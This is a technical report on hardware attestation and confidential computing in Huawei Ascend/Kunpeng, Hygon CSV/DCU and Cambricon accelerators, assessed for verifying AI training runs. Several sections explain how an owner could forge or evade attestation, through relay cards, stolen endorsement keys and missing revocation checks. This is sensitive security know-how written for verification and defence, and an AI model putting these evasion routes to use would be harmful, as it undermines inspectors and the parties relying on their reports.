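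The assumption about certificates is more awkward, because it relies on the cloud provider, which customers are not supposed to have to trust. In step 1, both customers need to know that they are exchanging keys with a real NPU, not a program imitating one. Dhar and colleagues assume that the provider can confirm this with a public key infrastructure, a system for issuing and checking certificates. If the provider could issue a false certificate, it could pose as the NPU and collect both keys. Certificates that lead back to Huawei would prevent this, but only for customers who trust Huawei.

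The experiments also provide little evidence about attestation in the ordinary sense. The program standing in for the model owner used a secret it already shared with the NPU. The published tests cover encryption, memory locking and task checking, but include no sample of the signed firmware statement.

All the protection is in software that Huawei controls. The prototype needed no new hardware, only about 2,000 lines of new code in the driver, the firmware and the software that connects the chip to PyTorch, a common framework for building models. In principle, Huawei could therefore add isolation to 910As already in use by signing a firmware update, and probably to later chips with the same parts. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because the chip accepts only firmware that Huawei has signed and the prototype's code will stay private. The conference's reviewers noted this concern but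 accepted it so that companies could submit work.

### From the prototype to NPU TEE

In its 2025 white paper, Huawei describes NPU TEE as a feature of Ascend. The host's operating system, drivers and AI software are outside the trusted area, as in the prototype. A component that Huawei calls a "TEE extension component" blocks them from the NPU's private memory, which holds the model, the user's input and all intermediate results. The NPU clears this memory before it starts work for another user. Huawei says the feature covers training and fine-tuning as well as inference, and works with PyTorch without changes to the model.

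NPU TEE probably draws on the Zurich research, since both come from Huawei and divide trust in much the same way. It may still work quite differently inside. Huawei does not say whether the extension component is a circuit or firmware, and Huawei's design connects the NPU to a "trusted interconnection bus" that the prototype did not have.

The measurement report contains the NPU's identity and security status, which is closer to what a verifier needs than anything in the prototype. Huawei says attestation covers the systems and software running on the NPU. That could mean only the firmware and task-management software, or it could include each customer's operators. Huawei also promises "task-level zero-trust verification" for a platform that combines Ascend and Kunpeng. This sounds like task attestation, but Huawei does not explain the steps or say whether the result appears in the report.

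The white paper's one example of NPU TEE in use is Celia, Huawei's assistant for its HarmonyOS devices, which sends requests too hard for the phone to models running inside the NPU's protected area. The phone releases its data only after the cloud machine passes TPM-based remote attestation. Huawei does not say whether that check includes the NPU's own measurement report.

### PMCC, which disguises models and data

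PMCC (Privacy and Model Confidential Computing) adds another layer for inference by disguising the model's weights, inputs and outputs with secret values called obfuscation factors. The NPU computes on the disguised numbers.

Inputs and weights can be disguised without changing the answer. In a toy example, multiplying the inputs (2, 5) by the weights (3, 1) gives 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. If a secret rule swaps both pairs, the inputs become (5, 2) and the weights (1, 3), and the sum is still 11. Someone who steals only the swapped weights has them in the wrong order. Huawei's method is presumably much more elaborate, but the company doesn't disclose it, so outsiders cannot test its claim that an attacker with full system rights could not recover the original values.

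The NPU generates and stores the factors in its protected area, and they are tied to that NPU. A disguised model therefore runs only on a chip with the matching factors. The disguise also covers host memory and the connections between accelerator cards. Huawei reports a performance loss of less than 1% when PMCC protects only the data, and around 5% when it protects the weights, with or without the data. Huawei does not name the chip, model or input length behind these figures.

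Tying a model to particular chips could help keep stolen weights from running elsewhere, but it would not show a verifier what a chip had been doing. Huawei mentions audit records of the disguising process, which might help if an outsider could see them and had reason to trust them.

### Unisec and the links between chips

The prototype protects a single NPU, while large models need many NPUs that exchange data constantly. Dhar and colleagues give the speed of the link between 910As as 480 gigabits (60 gigabytes) per second. The 910A's four AI CPUs together encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, about a tenth of the link's speed, and only around 1.6 on larger blocks of data. They conclude that protected links would need dedicated encryption hardware.

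In Huawei's proposed Unisec design, chips and servers that have passed a measurement check join a "trusted group" for a particular task. The members share a master key and derive a separate key from it for each session, and special circuits encrypt the traffic. The circuits do not have to store a large record for every connection, which makes it easier to change keys often. Huawei puts the throughput at hundreds of gigabits to terabits per second.

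It is unclear whether this is enough for the newest chips, because Huawei does not say whether its figure for Unisec applies to one link or to a whole chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the Ascend 950 series an interconnect bandwidth of 2 terabytes (16 terabits) per second. As of September 2025, Huawei described protection for entire clusters and for "superpods", its very large groups of linked chips, as a future development.

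### Which chips have these features

It is unknown which Ascend models ship with NPU TEE, PMCC or Unisec. The white paper's descriptions of the three name no model.

| Feature | Ascend model named | Published detail |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend-CC and GuardAIn | 910A | Research papers, with the code kept private |
| NPU TEE | None | Architecture and claims |
| PMCC | None | Architecture and approximate overheads |
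| Unisec | None | Architecture and a range of speeds |
| Passing an NPU to a confidential virtual machine | 310P | A line in release notes |

The last row concerns host-side protection. According to Huawei's release notes for version 25.3.0 of its Kunpeng confidential-computing software, a confidential virtual machine can take over a single 310P. This does not show that the 310P has an NPU TEE, because the host processor can provide the isolation.

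There are only hints about the 950 series. The white paper came out before these chips, which Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists for early 2026 (950PR) and the end of that year (950DT). Huawei reserves one feature, a set of access rules for cluster management software, for the "next-generation Ascend platform", but does not label NPU TEE this way. NPU TEE may therefore have already run on older chips, although a marketing document is weak evidence for that. Tom's Hardware reports that the 950PR and 950DT use the same silicon, so any security circuit in one is very likely in the other, though Huawei could enable it in only one of them.

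Huawei publishes technical documents for its newest hardware. Its guide to confidential virtual machines on the Kunpeng 950 explains how to set them up and covers remote attestation. The specifications for the same software list the devices that such a machine can take over, including network cards and storage drives, but no Ascend NPU. The list may not yet reflect what the hardware supports. Huawei's *Ascend 950 DCMI API* documents the commands administrators use to manage the NPU, such as resetting it. A command to fetch a measurement report would fit well there, but it is unknown whether one exists.

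No comparable user guide, attestation interface or sample report for NPU TEE is publicly known. Huawei may supply them under contract. Without a real report to examine, outsiders cannot determine basic facts such as whether it contains a nonce and which certificate signs it.

### A training run on thousands of chips

Suppose a laboratory trains a large model on thousands of Ascend chips with working task attestation. Each chip would refuse any operator sequence that differed from the approved program. Training programs include backward and update passes, which ordinary inference programs lack. A verifier who knew the approved program could therefore tell training from inference, which would be useful under an agreement that restricts only training.

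But here the laboratory owns both the model and the data. Dhar and colleagues have the NPU create just one key in this case. The laboratory would then approve its own program with its own key, and the chip would check that the laboratory got what it asked for. The tags would prove nothing to an outsider, since anyone who holds the key can compute them.

A foreign verifier would need the chip to sign a hash of the operator sequence, together with the verifier's nonce, using a device key. Huawei could probably add this in firmware. The verifier would also need to inspect the compiled program, or at least have someone it trusts do so, to know what the hash represents. Labs guard this code closely and often change it mid-run, and each change would produce a new hash.

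To estimate the size of the run, the verifier would also need to know how many training steps it included. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one step of training an 8-billion-parameter model on 4 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^17 operations, and 100,000 steps take about 1.9 × 10^22. Task attestation checks a program each time it runs but does not report how often it has run, so Huawei would have to add a counter that the owner could not reset.

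Even with a signed hash and a count, the report would not show what the training data contained. It also would not show whether the starting weights were random or came from an earlier model, because the tags prove only that the weights are the ones the model owner supplied.

The links between chips leave a larger gap. In a big run, each chip may hold only part of the model and depend on numbers from the others. Task attestation on one chip shows which operators it applied to those numbers, but not where they came from. A thousand accurate reports could fit either one large run or ten smaller ones. Unisec's trusted groups might distinguish these cases if each chip signed a list of its group's members. The shared master key would not be enough, because any member could probably use it to impersonate another.

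The owner could also run some chips on ordinary Huawei firmware, which executes any task the host sends. A verifier who requested a report from one of those chips might notice the different firmware, but would first have to know the chip existed.

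## What does the Kunpeng host processor add?

A host processor normally loads an accelerator's driver, sends the accelerator tasks and collects the results. If the accelerator cannot sign a report about itself, the host may still be able to report on the software that controls the accelerator. For an Ascend chip, that host can be Huawei's Kunpeng processor.

### TrustZone and CCA

Kunpeng uses Arm's architecture, which has four privilege levels. According to *CCX* (2026), applications run at EL0, an operating system at EL1, the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) at EL2, and the most trusted firmware at EL3. Software at a higher level can generally read and interrupt whatever runs below it, so whoever controls the hypervisor can read every ordinary virtual machine on the server.

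TrustZone, which Arm introduced in 2004, adds a second set of levels called the secure world. A memory controller blocks software in the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory, and the processor can switch between worlds only through the EL3 firmware. The secure world was meant for small jobs such as checking fingerprints on a phone. Huawei's *Introduction* to confidential computing on the Kunpeng 950 explains that a traditional TrustZone system runs only programs approved by the device's maker, which rules out a customer's own Linux system.

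Arm introduced CCA with Armv9 in 2021 and designed it for whole virtual machines. It adds a Realm world to hold them. The EL3 firmware keeps a table of which world may use each page of physical memory, and the hardware checks accesses against it. The hypervisor still starts and stops the virtual machines and assigns their memory, but it can't read their contents. A small program called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) enforces this and isolates the virtual machines from each other.

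### How virtCCA imitates CCA on older chips

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) expected CCA hardware to take years to reach the market, so they rebuilt its main functions on TrustZone in *virtCCA*. Half of them worked at Huawei, which now offers virtCCA for Kunpeng servers.

virtCCA runs confidential virtual machines inside the secure world. It relies on Secure EL2, a hypervisor level that Arm added to the secure world in Armv8.4. A program of about 4,000 lines, the TrustZone Management Monitor (TMM), runs at that level and does the job of CCA's RMM. When the host asks for a new virtual machine, the TMM copies the machine's starting image into secure memory. It also controls the tables that map each machine's addresses to physical memory, so no machine can reach another's pages.

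virtCCA allocates memory less flexibly than CCA does. TrustZone's controller can mark only eight regions as secure or non-secure, far too few for pages scattered across a server. virtCCA therefore sets aside one large block at start-up, which ordinary virtual machines cannot use even when it is empty.

The Kunpeng 920 server that Xu and colleagues tested had no Secure EL2, so they ran the TMM at EL3. Huawei says the commercial version of virtCCA uses Secure EL2, yet its *Enabling Device Passthrough* refers users to a BIOS manual for the Kunpeng 920. Some later chips sold under that name probably have Secure EL2. If so, a verifier can't tell from the processor's name whether a server has it.

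In tests with Secure EL2, virtCCA slowed processor and memory work by about 1.8% on average. The virtCCA paper reports an overhead of up to 29.7% for programs that use the network or disk heavily. virtCCA's threat model excludes physical attacks. Huawei has since added encryption of the secure memory, which should make it harder for the machine's owner to learn anything by tapping the memory chips.

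### What the measurement token contains

A virtCCA attestation, which Huawei calls a measurement token, has two signed parts.

| Part | Main contents | Signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Platform token | Hashes of the start-up firmware, including the TMM; hardware settings; the platform's identity | Initial attestation key, kept in the hardware root of trust |
| Virtual machine token | Hash of the machine's initial code and data; any later measurements; the verifier's nonce | A second key, which the TMM uses |

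Huawei's *Measurement Startup* says that the Kunpeng HSM is the root of trust and stores the platform measurements. In the design by Xu and colleagues, the root of trust also signs them, so on Kunpeng the HSM very likely signs the platform token. The TMM, which is software, signs the other part.

The two parts fit together as follows:

platform token = Sign( first key: firmware hashes, H(second public key) )

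virtual machine token = Sign( second key: nonce, virtual machine's hash )

The firmware generates the second key before the TMM starts. The platform token includes a hash of the second public key, so a verifier who accepts the first signature can check that the second signature came from the same server. An owner who installed a modified TMM would change one of the firmware hashes.

Xu and colleagues argue that even a compromised TMM could not produce a false report that passes verification, because the TMM never has the first key. Their argument holds if someone alters the TMM before start-up. But an attacker who took over a genuine, running TMM could probably use the second key to sign a false virtual machine token, and the platform token would still show the correct hash.

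In Huawei's description of the process, customers themselves calculate one part of the expected result, the virtual machine's hash, from the kernel and settings they supplied. To check the platform, the verifier sends a hash of the chip's public key to a "remote attestation server", which returns the certificate chain and the reference values for the firmware. Huawei does not say who runs this server, but it is probably Huawei. Each request identifies the chip, so a dishonest server operator could answer differently for one machine. A foreign verifier could partly guard against this by comparing the reference values for many machines of the same model.

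Huawei says the token's format is consistent with that of Arm's CCA, whose design is public. IETF's *CCA Reference Attestation Token* (2026) describes a token that, like Kunpeng's, covers both the virtual machine and the platform. A verifier may therefore be able to read Kunpeng tokens without Huawei's software, but would still need Huawei's certificates and reference values.

### Giving one virtual machine control of a device

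A confidential virtual machine is of little use for AI if all its data has to go through the host to reach the accelerator. Either the host would see the data, or the virtual machine would have to encrypt it and the accelerator decrypt it. Device passthrough lets the virtual machine control the accelerator directly. This is risky because accelerators can read and write the server's memory without going through the processor's cores, so something must restrict which memory they can reach.

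Huawei's framework for this is CoDA (Confidential Device Assignment). It uses two parts of the Kunpeng chip: its own SMMU, which translates the addresses that devices use, and PCIPC, a protection controller. Huawei's *Device Passthrough (Physical Functions)* places PCIPC in the PCIe root complex, the point where plug-in cards connect to the processor. For an NPU, the process would run roughly like this:

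1. The host assigns the NPU to a confidential virtual machine, and PCIPC moves the NPU's connection into the secure world.
2. Kunpeng blocks attempts by host software to reach the NPU.
3. When the NPU tries to read or write server memory, the SMMU checks the address against a table in the secure world that covers only that virtual machine's memory.
4. The virtual machine runs the NPU's driver and sends it tasks.

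Kunpeng does all the filtering, so the device needs no security functions of its own. Huawei's *Enabling Confidential Device Passthrough* lists Nvidia's A100 among the verified devices, and that GPU predates Nvidia's first models with confidential computing. Huawei's *Overview* of another setup covers the C500, an accelerator from the Chinese company MetaX.

An early version of PCIPC could isolate only a whole PCIe port. Huawei later let several virtual machines share one card if the card can present itself as several virtual devices. The host keeps control of the card's main function, and each virtual device sends its data through the secure table.

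CoDA protects the link against software on the host. It probably doesn't protect it against someone with a probe on the card slot, because a device that cannot decrypt must receive its data unencrypted. PCIPC can control only traffic that passes through Kunpeng, so it can't control any data that NPUs exchange over direct links, which the 910A supports.

The more serious gap is that Kunpeng does not verify the device's identity. Huawei states that virtCCA passthrough "does not support device authentication". If an owner built a card with a programmable chip that reported the same identification numbers as an Ascend 310P, PCIPC would isolate it just as it would a real one. Gu and colleagues explain that in the newer TDISP scheme, the device must prove its identity and firmware before it can access the virtual machine's private memory.

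A false card could also interfere with the virtual machine. The Kunpeng 950 version of Huawei's *Enabling Device Passthrough* warns that the SMMU cannot stop a malicious device from accessing unauthorised memory inside the virtual machine it serves. The missing function, stage 1 translation, would limit the device to particular buffers. Without it, a false card could probably rewrite the virtual machine's software after the TMM had measured it, and the token would then give the correct hash for software that was no longer running.

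### From network cards to Ascend

Huawei lists newly supported devices in the release notes for its Kunpeng BoostKit software, on pages titled *Change Description* or *Feature Updates*. Most of the dates below come from matching these notes to the monthly entries in Huawei's *What's New*, so they are approximate.

| Release | Approximate date | Device support |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei BoostKit 24.0.0 | 2024 | PCIe passthrough for network cards, drives and GPUs |
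| Huawei BoostKit 25.1.RC1 | August 2025 | Virtual devices on shared network cards and drives |
| Huawei BoostKit 25.2.RC2 | September 2025 | Virtual devices on network cards that use RoCE, a protocol for fast data transfer between servers |
| Huawei BoostKit 25.3.0 | December 2025 | A single Ascend 310P |
| Huawei BoostKit 26.0.RC1 | March 2026 | Inference on a single Ascend card in a confidential container |
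| Huawei BoostKit 26.1.RC1 | Later in 2026 | First CCA Kit, for Kunpeng 950 |

A confidential container is a packaged application that runs inside a confidential virtual machine. The March release makes it easier to deploy a model in such a container, but Huawei does not name the Ascend card it tested.

Both notes on Ascend cover single cards, and the second specifies inference. Neither mentions training or a virtual machine with several NPUs. Huawei may have tested larger setups without publishing the results, but public documents do not show that virtCCA can protect even one ordinary eight-NPU training server.

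The last release in the table moves from virtCCA to real CCA. According to Huawei's *Introduction* to the CCA Kit, confidential virtual machines on the Kunpeng 950 run in the Armv9 Realm world. Each can have up to 512 GB of memory, and Huawei's *Specifications* put the average slowdown for network and storage passthrough below 15%. Huawei supplies the RMM, the program that keeps the virtual machines apart, and installs it at the factory. The BIOS has a function for decrypting the RMM, so Huawei probably ships it encrypted, in which case outsiders can't read it.

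On CCA hardware, the CCA Kit still does not authenticate passthrough devices, and its list of supported devices contains no NPU. As of early December 2026, the latest publicly known releases are 26.1.RC1 for the CCA Kit and 26.0.RC1 for virtCCA.

### Tying the host's report to the accelerator

A Kunpeng attestation token could still be useful evidence of the instructions sent to an Ascend NPU, provided that the measured virtual machine contains the NPU driver and the training program, and that no other software on the server can send the NPU tasks. The token would not be evidence that a real NPU received the instructions or that its firmware followed them.

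Having the NPU sign its own report would help, but a signature alone would not be enough. An owner could put a fake card in the server and keep a genuine NPU in another room. When the virtual machine sent a nonce, the fake card would forward it to the genuine NPU and return the signed answer. The report would pass verification even though the fake card was running the workload.

To prevent this, the signed report has to include a public key whose private half never leaves the NPU. The virtual machine uses this key to set up an encrypted channel, so a fake card that only relays messages cannot read the data. The virtual machine can then add a hash of the NPU's report to its own measurements, using a command virtCCA already has. A remote verifier would receive one token covering both chips. The Nvidia machines on Alibaba Cloud already have this kind of encrypted channel between processor and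 GPU, but the two chips produce separate reports.

In its September 2025 white paper, Huawei describes a plan for the same kind of link. Its joint Ascend and Kunpeng platform, "A+K", connects a protected area on the processor, based on virtCCA or CCA, to the NPU TEE on the accelerator. Each chip has its own hardware root of trust. A security protocol on the bus between them keeps ordinary host software out, and a "cross-device trust transfer protocol" is supposed to extend trust from one chip to the other. Remote attestation covers the software on both chips.

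Huawei does not explain how the trust transfer works, so it is unknown whether the NPU proves its identity to Kunpeng with its own key, whether the channel depends on that key, and whether a verifier would receive one report or two. Huawei described the platform in the present tense but named no chip models and gave no release date. It may have delivered the platform to some customers since then. The public CCA Kit does not appear to include the platform, since the kit lacks device authentication and so cannot tie a particular NPU to the host's report.

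Huawei Cloud's broader plan, xEnclave, would combine protected areas on processors and accelerators into a cluster. Before joining, each chip would have to prove its identity and measurements to a root of trust spread over several devices. A customer could then attest the whole cluster at once. This would come closer to what a verifier of a large training run needs, but Huawei still presented it as future work in September 2025.

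## What do Hygon's processors and accelerators offer?

Hygon has published code that checks a signed report from its accelerator, the DCU, but no such code is publicly known for Ascend. The security features of Hygon's server processors are still recognisably based on the original AMD design.

### How Hygon got AMD's design

In April 2016, AMD announced a joint venture with THATIC, an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *China Calling* (Smith, 2016) reports that AMD would supply designs for x86 processors and the other parts of a server chip, along with a good deal of engineering help, in return for $293 million. AMD also told investors that it expected royalties on the products.

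The partners set up two companies. AMD owned 51% of Haiguang Microelectronics, which licensed the designs and handled production. THATIC owned 70% of the company that designs the chips, now known as Hygon. WikiChip attributes this arrangement to the complicated cross-licensing of x86: AMD controlled the company that used the designs, so no licence had to be transferred. The most important design was Zen, AMD's new processor core at the time. AMD's Zen server chips also contain a small secure processor that manages the keys for encrypted memory, and Hygon very probably received that design too.

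In June 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) put both companies on a US trade blacklist, along with THATIC and its majority owner, the supercomputer maker Sugon. The Bureau noted that Sugon had acknowledged military users of its machines and was helping to lead China's work on exascale supercomputers. Anyone sending these companies an item covered by US export rules then needed a licence, which the Bureau would refuse by default. Hygon kept what AMD had already delivered, but it became hard to get newer designs and probably also AMD's unpublished fixes for the old ones.

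Hygon has since added its own security features. According to GMT8 Press' *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (2026), the company announced in spring 2026 that its processors and DCUs both support confidential computing and trusted computing. The news item gives no technical detail, and Hygon's contributions to Chinese versions of Linux are much better evidence of these features.

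### CSV in three generations

Hygon's confidential virtual machines use CSV (China Secure Virtualization). Jiang describes three generations of CSV for Linux developers in *Documentation/arch/x86*. The last column below adds the closest AMD feature.

| Generation | What it adds | Closest AMD feature |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | Encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key | SEV |
| CSV2 | Also encrypts the virtual machine's processor registers | SEV-ES |
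| CSV3 | Blocks outside access to the virtual machine's private memory | SEV-SNP |

The secure processor manages the keys, and a circuit on the chip encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. In the first generation, the host could still read the register contents that the processor saves whenever it pauses a virtual machine, but CSV2 prevents this.

Encryption does not stop the host from moving things around. The host normally controls the table that maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. Suppose a virtual machine keeps its current security settings in one page and an outdated copy in another. The host can't read either page, but it could make the address of the current settings lead to the outdated copy, which would decrypt properly because both pages have the same key. OpenAnolis, a Chinese Linux community, says CSV prevents such remapping. Judging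 by Jiang's description, the protection arrived with CSV3, which works like this:

1. The host sets aside physical memory and hands it to the secure processor.
2. The secure processor enters this memory in the virtual machine's address table, which the host can no longer change.
3. Isolation hardware, which only the secure processor can configure, blocks every read or write from outside the virtual machine.
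4. If the virtual machine wants to share a page with the host, for example to send network traffic, it touches one of two reserved pages. This interrupts the virtual machine, and the host passes the request to the secure processor.
5. The secure processor checks that the request came from a reserved page and then opens the shared page to the host.

CSV3 differs from AMD's third generation, SEV-SNP, in which the host still manages the address table and the hardware checks its entries.

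The administrator has to reserve memory for CSV3 when the server starts, up to 80% of the total. The default is zero, so a server with a CSV3 processor may be unable to run any CSV3 virtual machines. A verifier therefore cannot rely on the processor's model number and needs a report from the virtual machine itself.

### What Hygon kept and what it changed

Linux detects CSV and CSV2 by reading the same two bits of the same processor identification code that AMD uses for SEV and SEV-ES. The register that shows whether they are active is also AMD's. For CSV3, Hygon chose bit 30 in both the code and the register, far from the bits AMD uses for SEV-SNP.

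Hygon's key scheme also comes from AMD. It defines six key roles, each with a code number. AMD's SEV has the same six roles and numbers, but its root and signing keys carry AMD's name instead of Hygon's. *anolis-cloud-kernel/drivers/virt* also refers to the "Hygon PSP", using AMD's old abbreviation for its secure processor.

Software for the DCU finds the accelerators through a system folder named "kfd", which comes from AMD's GPU computing driver. That driver is open source, so the folder is not evidence that the DCU's circuits also come from AMD.

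Hygon replaced AMD's cryptography with China's SM algorithms, so it encrypts memory with SM4 instead of AES. It also wrote its own commands for attestation from inside a virtual machine. *支持Hygon CSV vm attestation功能* (福兵, 2021) is a December 2021 request for this feature in the Anolis version of Linux, and the developers had marked it as done by the following March. *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest* (wojiaohanliyang, 2024) is the equivalent request for CSV3 on a newer kernel, made three years later.

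### What a virtual machine can prove

A CSV virtual machine's identity begins with a key built into each Hygon processor and a certificate that Hygon signs for that key. According to Alibaba Cloud, the customer supplies the virtual machine's files and their expected hash. The secure processor then computes the hash of the files and does not start the machine if the hashes differ.

Once the virtual machine is running, software inside it can request a signed report. Hygon's *csv_rs/api/guest/types.rs* defines the contents: the hash taken at launch, the rules under which the machine runs, labels chosen by the customer, and challenge data with a nonce. A newer format adds the build number of the secure processor's firmware and five measurement registers. One register always repeats the launch hash. The others are probably for software that the machine loads later, which the launch hash cannot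 cover.

Customers can use the report to check that an encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine. In the container system that Alibaba Cloud describes, the report includes information about the public key for the connection. A key server checks the report and only then releases the key that decrypts the customer's software.

### Checking a report from a DCU

In *csv-rs 0.1.0*, fangbaoshun, who has a Hygon email address, published a software library that handles reports from both Hygon's processors and its DCUs. Its open-source licence lets anyone read, use and change it. Hygon's *csv_rs/api/dcu/mod.rs* contains the procedure for the DCU:

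1. The program finds the DCUs in the machine and sends each one a 64-byte value, which serves as the nonce.
2. Each DCU returns a signed report with this value and the chip's identifier.
3. The program looks for the chip's certificates in a local folder. If they are missing, it downloads them from Hygon's server, using the chip's identifier.
4. It compares the value in the report with the one it sent.
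5. It checks a chain of signatures:

HRK → HSK → CEK → report

Hygon uses its root key (HRK) to certify a signing key (HSK), which certifies the chip endorsement key (CEK) of each DCU. The DCU's report must carry a valid signature from its CEK. Hygon's *Module certs* states that the library has a built-in copy of the root certificate from Hygon's website. The certificates use SM2 signatures, as Hygon's *csv_rs/certs/csv/cert/mod.rs* shows.

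A foreign verifier could therefore read the checking code, store the certificates in advance and check DCU reports without contacting Hygon again. It would have to add a check for revoked certificates, because this procedure lacks one. Alibaba's log for Nvidia GPUs includes that step.

The report itself is short. Hygon's *csv_rs/api/dcu/types.rs* lists these fields:

| Field | Size in bytes | Content |
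|---|---|---|
| Version | 4 | Version of the report format |
| Chip ID | 16 | Identifier of the DCU |
| User data | 64 | The value that the requester sent |
| Measure | 32 | "Measurement data", with no further definition |
| Reserved | 128 | No stated use |
| Signature usage and algorithm | 8 | The purpose of the signature and how to check it |

The signature covers all 252 bytes. The report identifies the chip and may also describe the firmware, depending on what the "measure" field contains. That field is the right length for an SM3 hash, and it more likely describes firmware than a workload, because the requester names a chip but no job. But the code does not define the field, whereas Hygon's code for virtual machines defines a field of the same name as the launch hash.

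The library prints the measurement but doesn't compare it with anything. A successful check therefore means a chip certified by Hygon answered the request. It would succeed with any firmware that could still get a report signed, including an old version with known flaws.

Anyone with a few DCUs could test whether the value is a firmware hash. It almost certainly is if it is identical on several chips with the same firmware, changes after a firmware update, and stays the same when the chips run a different job. The verifier would still need Hygon's reference values to know which firmware the hash belongs to.

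The user data field can't fill the gap. An owner could put the hash of a training program there, but the DCU would sign whatever it received, whether or not it had run that program.

The report also has no named field for a DCU public key, so the report alone does not rule out a fake card that relays requests to a genuine chip. Hygon may use the reserved bytes or a separate protocol to tie the DCU to its host.

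The code does not specify a DCU model, so it is unclear whether models such as the DCU-3G, which received a Chinese security certification in 2026, can produce these reports.

### Adding a TPM as a second root of trust

Every certificate chain described so far ends at Hygon, and some customers don't want to depend on the processor's maker alone. CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a scheme that adds a TPM and a certificate authority of the customer's choice. The first version is in production on Hygon CSV, and versions for AMD and Intel processors are in development.

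The TPM on the server's board generates a signing key that never leaves it, and the authority certifies this key when the server is registered. Each new confidential virtual machine has a virtual TPM, a software version that runs in a protected area and has its own key. The hypervisor forwards its request for a certificate to the physical TPM, which obtains one from the authority. The virtual TPM then measures the virtual machine's boot and signs a report, which gives the verifier a second chain:

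authority → physical TPM's key → virtual TPM's key → report

The verifier can check this together with Hygon's own report on the same virtual machine.

OpenAnolis writes that Chinese policies on domestic technology and data security call for a root of trust under independent domestic control. It adds that most users do not fully trust cloud companies or other third parties. The TPM scheme can address both of these separate concerns, depending on who makes the TPM and who runs the authority.

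For a foreign verifier, the authority could be an international inspectorate that certifies TPMs it has chosen itself. Hygon could not then forge a complete set of evidence on a laptop, because it would also need a key certified by the inspectorate. However, the data centre's owner would hold the TPMs, and the virtual TPM would still rely on CSV to protect its key. Hygon and the owner could probably work together to extract that key and sign false reports. The scheme also covers only the host, so it adds nothing to the evidence about a DCU.

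Shang, Lin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2024) take the idea further in *CCxTrust*. They combine the processor's built-in root of trust, which they call a black box, with the TPM's, which they call a white box, in a single attestation protocol. Their prototype runs on AMD's SEV-SNP. They report that the combined protocol made attestation 24% more efficient, but that their protected TPM performed about 16% worse than a standard one.

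In their design, one authority certifies the TPM and also acts as the processor's owner certificate authority. Hygon also lists an owner certificate authority among its key roles, and its certificates have room for two signatures. If Hygon's firmware uses this role as AMD's does, an inspectorate could sign a processor's platform key during a visit. The inspectorate could later recognise the processor by that signature and would depend less on Hygon's root key.

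### Weaknesses that may have come with the design

Hygon may have inherited flaws along with AMD's design. Shang and colleagues cite research showing that attackers could exploit outdated firmware or design flaws to bypass attestation in AMD's SEV. They also mention a physical attack that extracted protected keys from the TPM that AMD implements in firmware. Both findings concern AMD's chips, and only tests on Hygon's own chips could settle whether they have the same weaknesses.

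A flaw in the licensed circuits, or in code permanently built into the chip, would very likely have carried over to Hygon's chips unless Hygon redesigned that part. Hygon could not repair it in chips it has already sold. A flaw in the updatable firmware is easier to fix, but the fix protects a verifier only if the chip blocks the old version from loading. It is unknown whether Hygon's chips do this.

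Hygon's new features do not remove this concern. CSV3 expands the role of the secure processor, which alone configures the isolation hardware and could undo the isolation if compromised. The SM algorithms protect data no better than AES if an attacker can obtain the keys.

The library requests a chip's certificates from Hygon's server using only the chip's identifier. For SEV-SNP, AMD's server also needs the firmware's version numbers, because AMD derives the signing key partly from them. A thief who obtains a key through old AMD firmware therefore cannot use it to pose as newer firmware. The lack of version numbers in Hygon's request suggests that its keys may not have this protection, in which case a key stolen through one flawed firmware version could also be used to pose as later versions.

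Hygon's chips appear to keep the same endorsement key whatever firmware they run. If so, someone who stole the key through an old flaw could sign convincing reports for the rest of the chip's life. Updating the firmware would not prevent this, and neither would checking the build number in the newer virtual machine report, since the thief could fill in any number. The remaining defence would be to revoke the chip's certificate, but the DCU procedure in csv-rs does not check for revocation. An owner who wanted to deceive inspectors could try to steal the keys from its own chips.

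### More open than Huawei, but not necessarily more secure

Outsiders can get attestation tools for both companies' host processors. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* lists Hygon CSV among the technologies that Trustee, an open-source verification service, can check. Kunpeng's *Deploying the Remote Attestation SDK* explains how to install a kit for checking virtual machines on Huawei's processors. The documentation for Confidential Containers, the project behind Trustee, lists Hygon CSV and Arm's CCA but neither the DCU nor Ascend, though such lists often lag behind the software.

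The difference between Hygon and Huawei is in their accelerators. The attestation report format, root certificate and checking code for Hygon's DCU are all public, while Huawei has described the contents of Ascend's reports only in general terms.

Public checking code shows what a verifier examines, but not how well the chip guards its key or whether the secure processor's firmware is sound. Whether an attacker can forge a report depends on both. Huawei has some evidence on these points. A Dutch laboratory examined its boot code, though not on a named Ascend chip, and Huawei's researchers published a design for task attestation on the 910A. Nothing in csv-rs suggests that a DCU has an equivalent.

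Hygon's openness would still let a foreign laboratory that bought a supported DCU request an attestation report and begin working out what the "measure" field contains. With an Ascend chip, the laboratory would first have to ask Huawei for the report format.

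## What is known about Cambricon and the other Chinese accelerator makers?

Five web searches found no Cambricon product document that describes secure boot, firmware signing or isolated execution on its MLU accelerator cards. They included searches for developer documents and patents, and the searches on secure boot and firmware signing were in two languages. They did not cover the contents of Cambricon's developer site, its listing prospectuses or the patent databases, any of which could contain a description. A hardware manual and an annual report provide some indirect evidence.

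### A serial number that anyone could copy

Cambricon's *MLU370-M8 Intelligent Accelerating Card Product Manual* (2021), on file with the US Federal Communications Commission, is for engineers who design server boards. The MLU370-M8 is a 300-watt card with 48 GB of memory for training and running models. The server can read registers on the card, which include a manufacturer code, a firmware version and a 12-digit serial number.

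Cambricon's example serial number is 552006300018. It appears to be four other register values joined together: card type 55, date 2006 (June 2020), manufacturer 3 and sequence number 00018. Someone who had seen one card could therefore guess the serial numbers of others. A fake card could return any of them, since reading a register involves no secret key or signature. The card may also have a cryptographic identity, but the manual does not describe one.

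The card's connector also carries signals for JTAG, a standard chip-testing interface that can often read or change a chip's internal state. Makers of secure chips usually disable JTAG before sale or lock it with a key. Cambricon lists the JTAG pins but doesn't say whether it does either. The connector standard reserves another pin for firmware recovery, but Cambricon gives it no function on this card.

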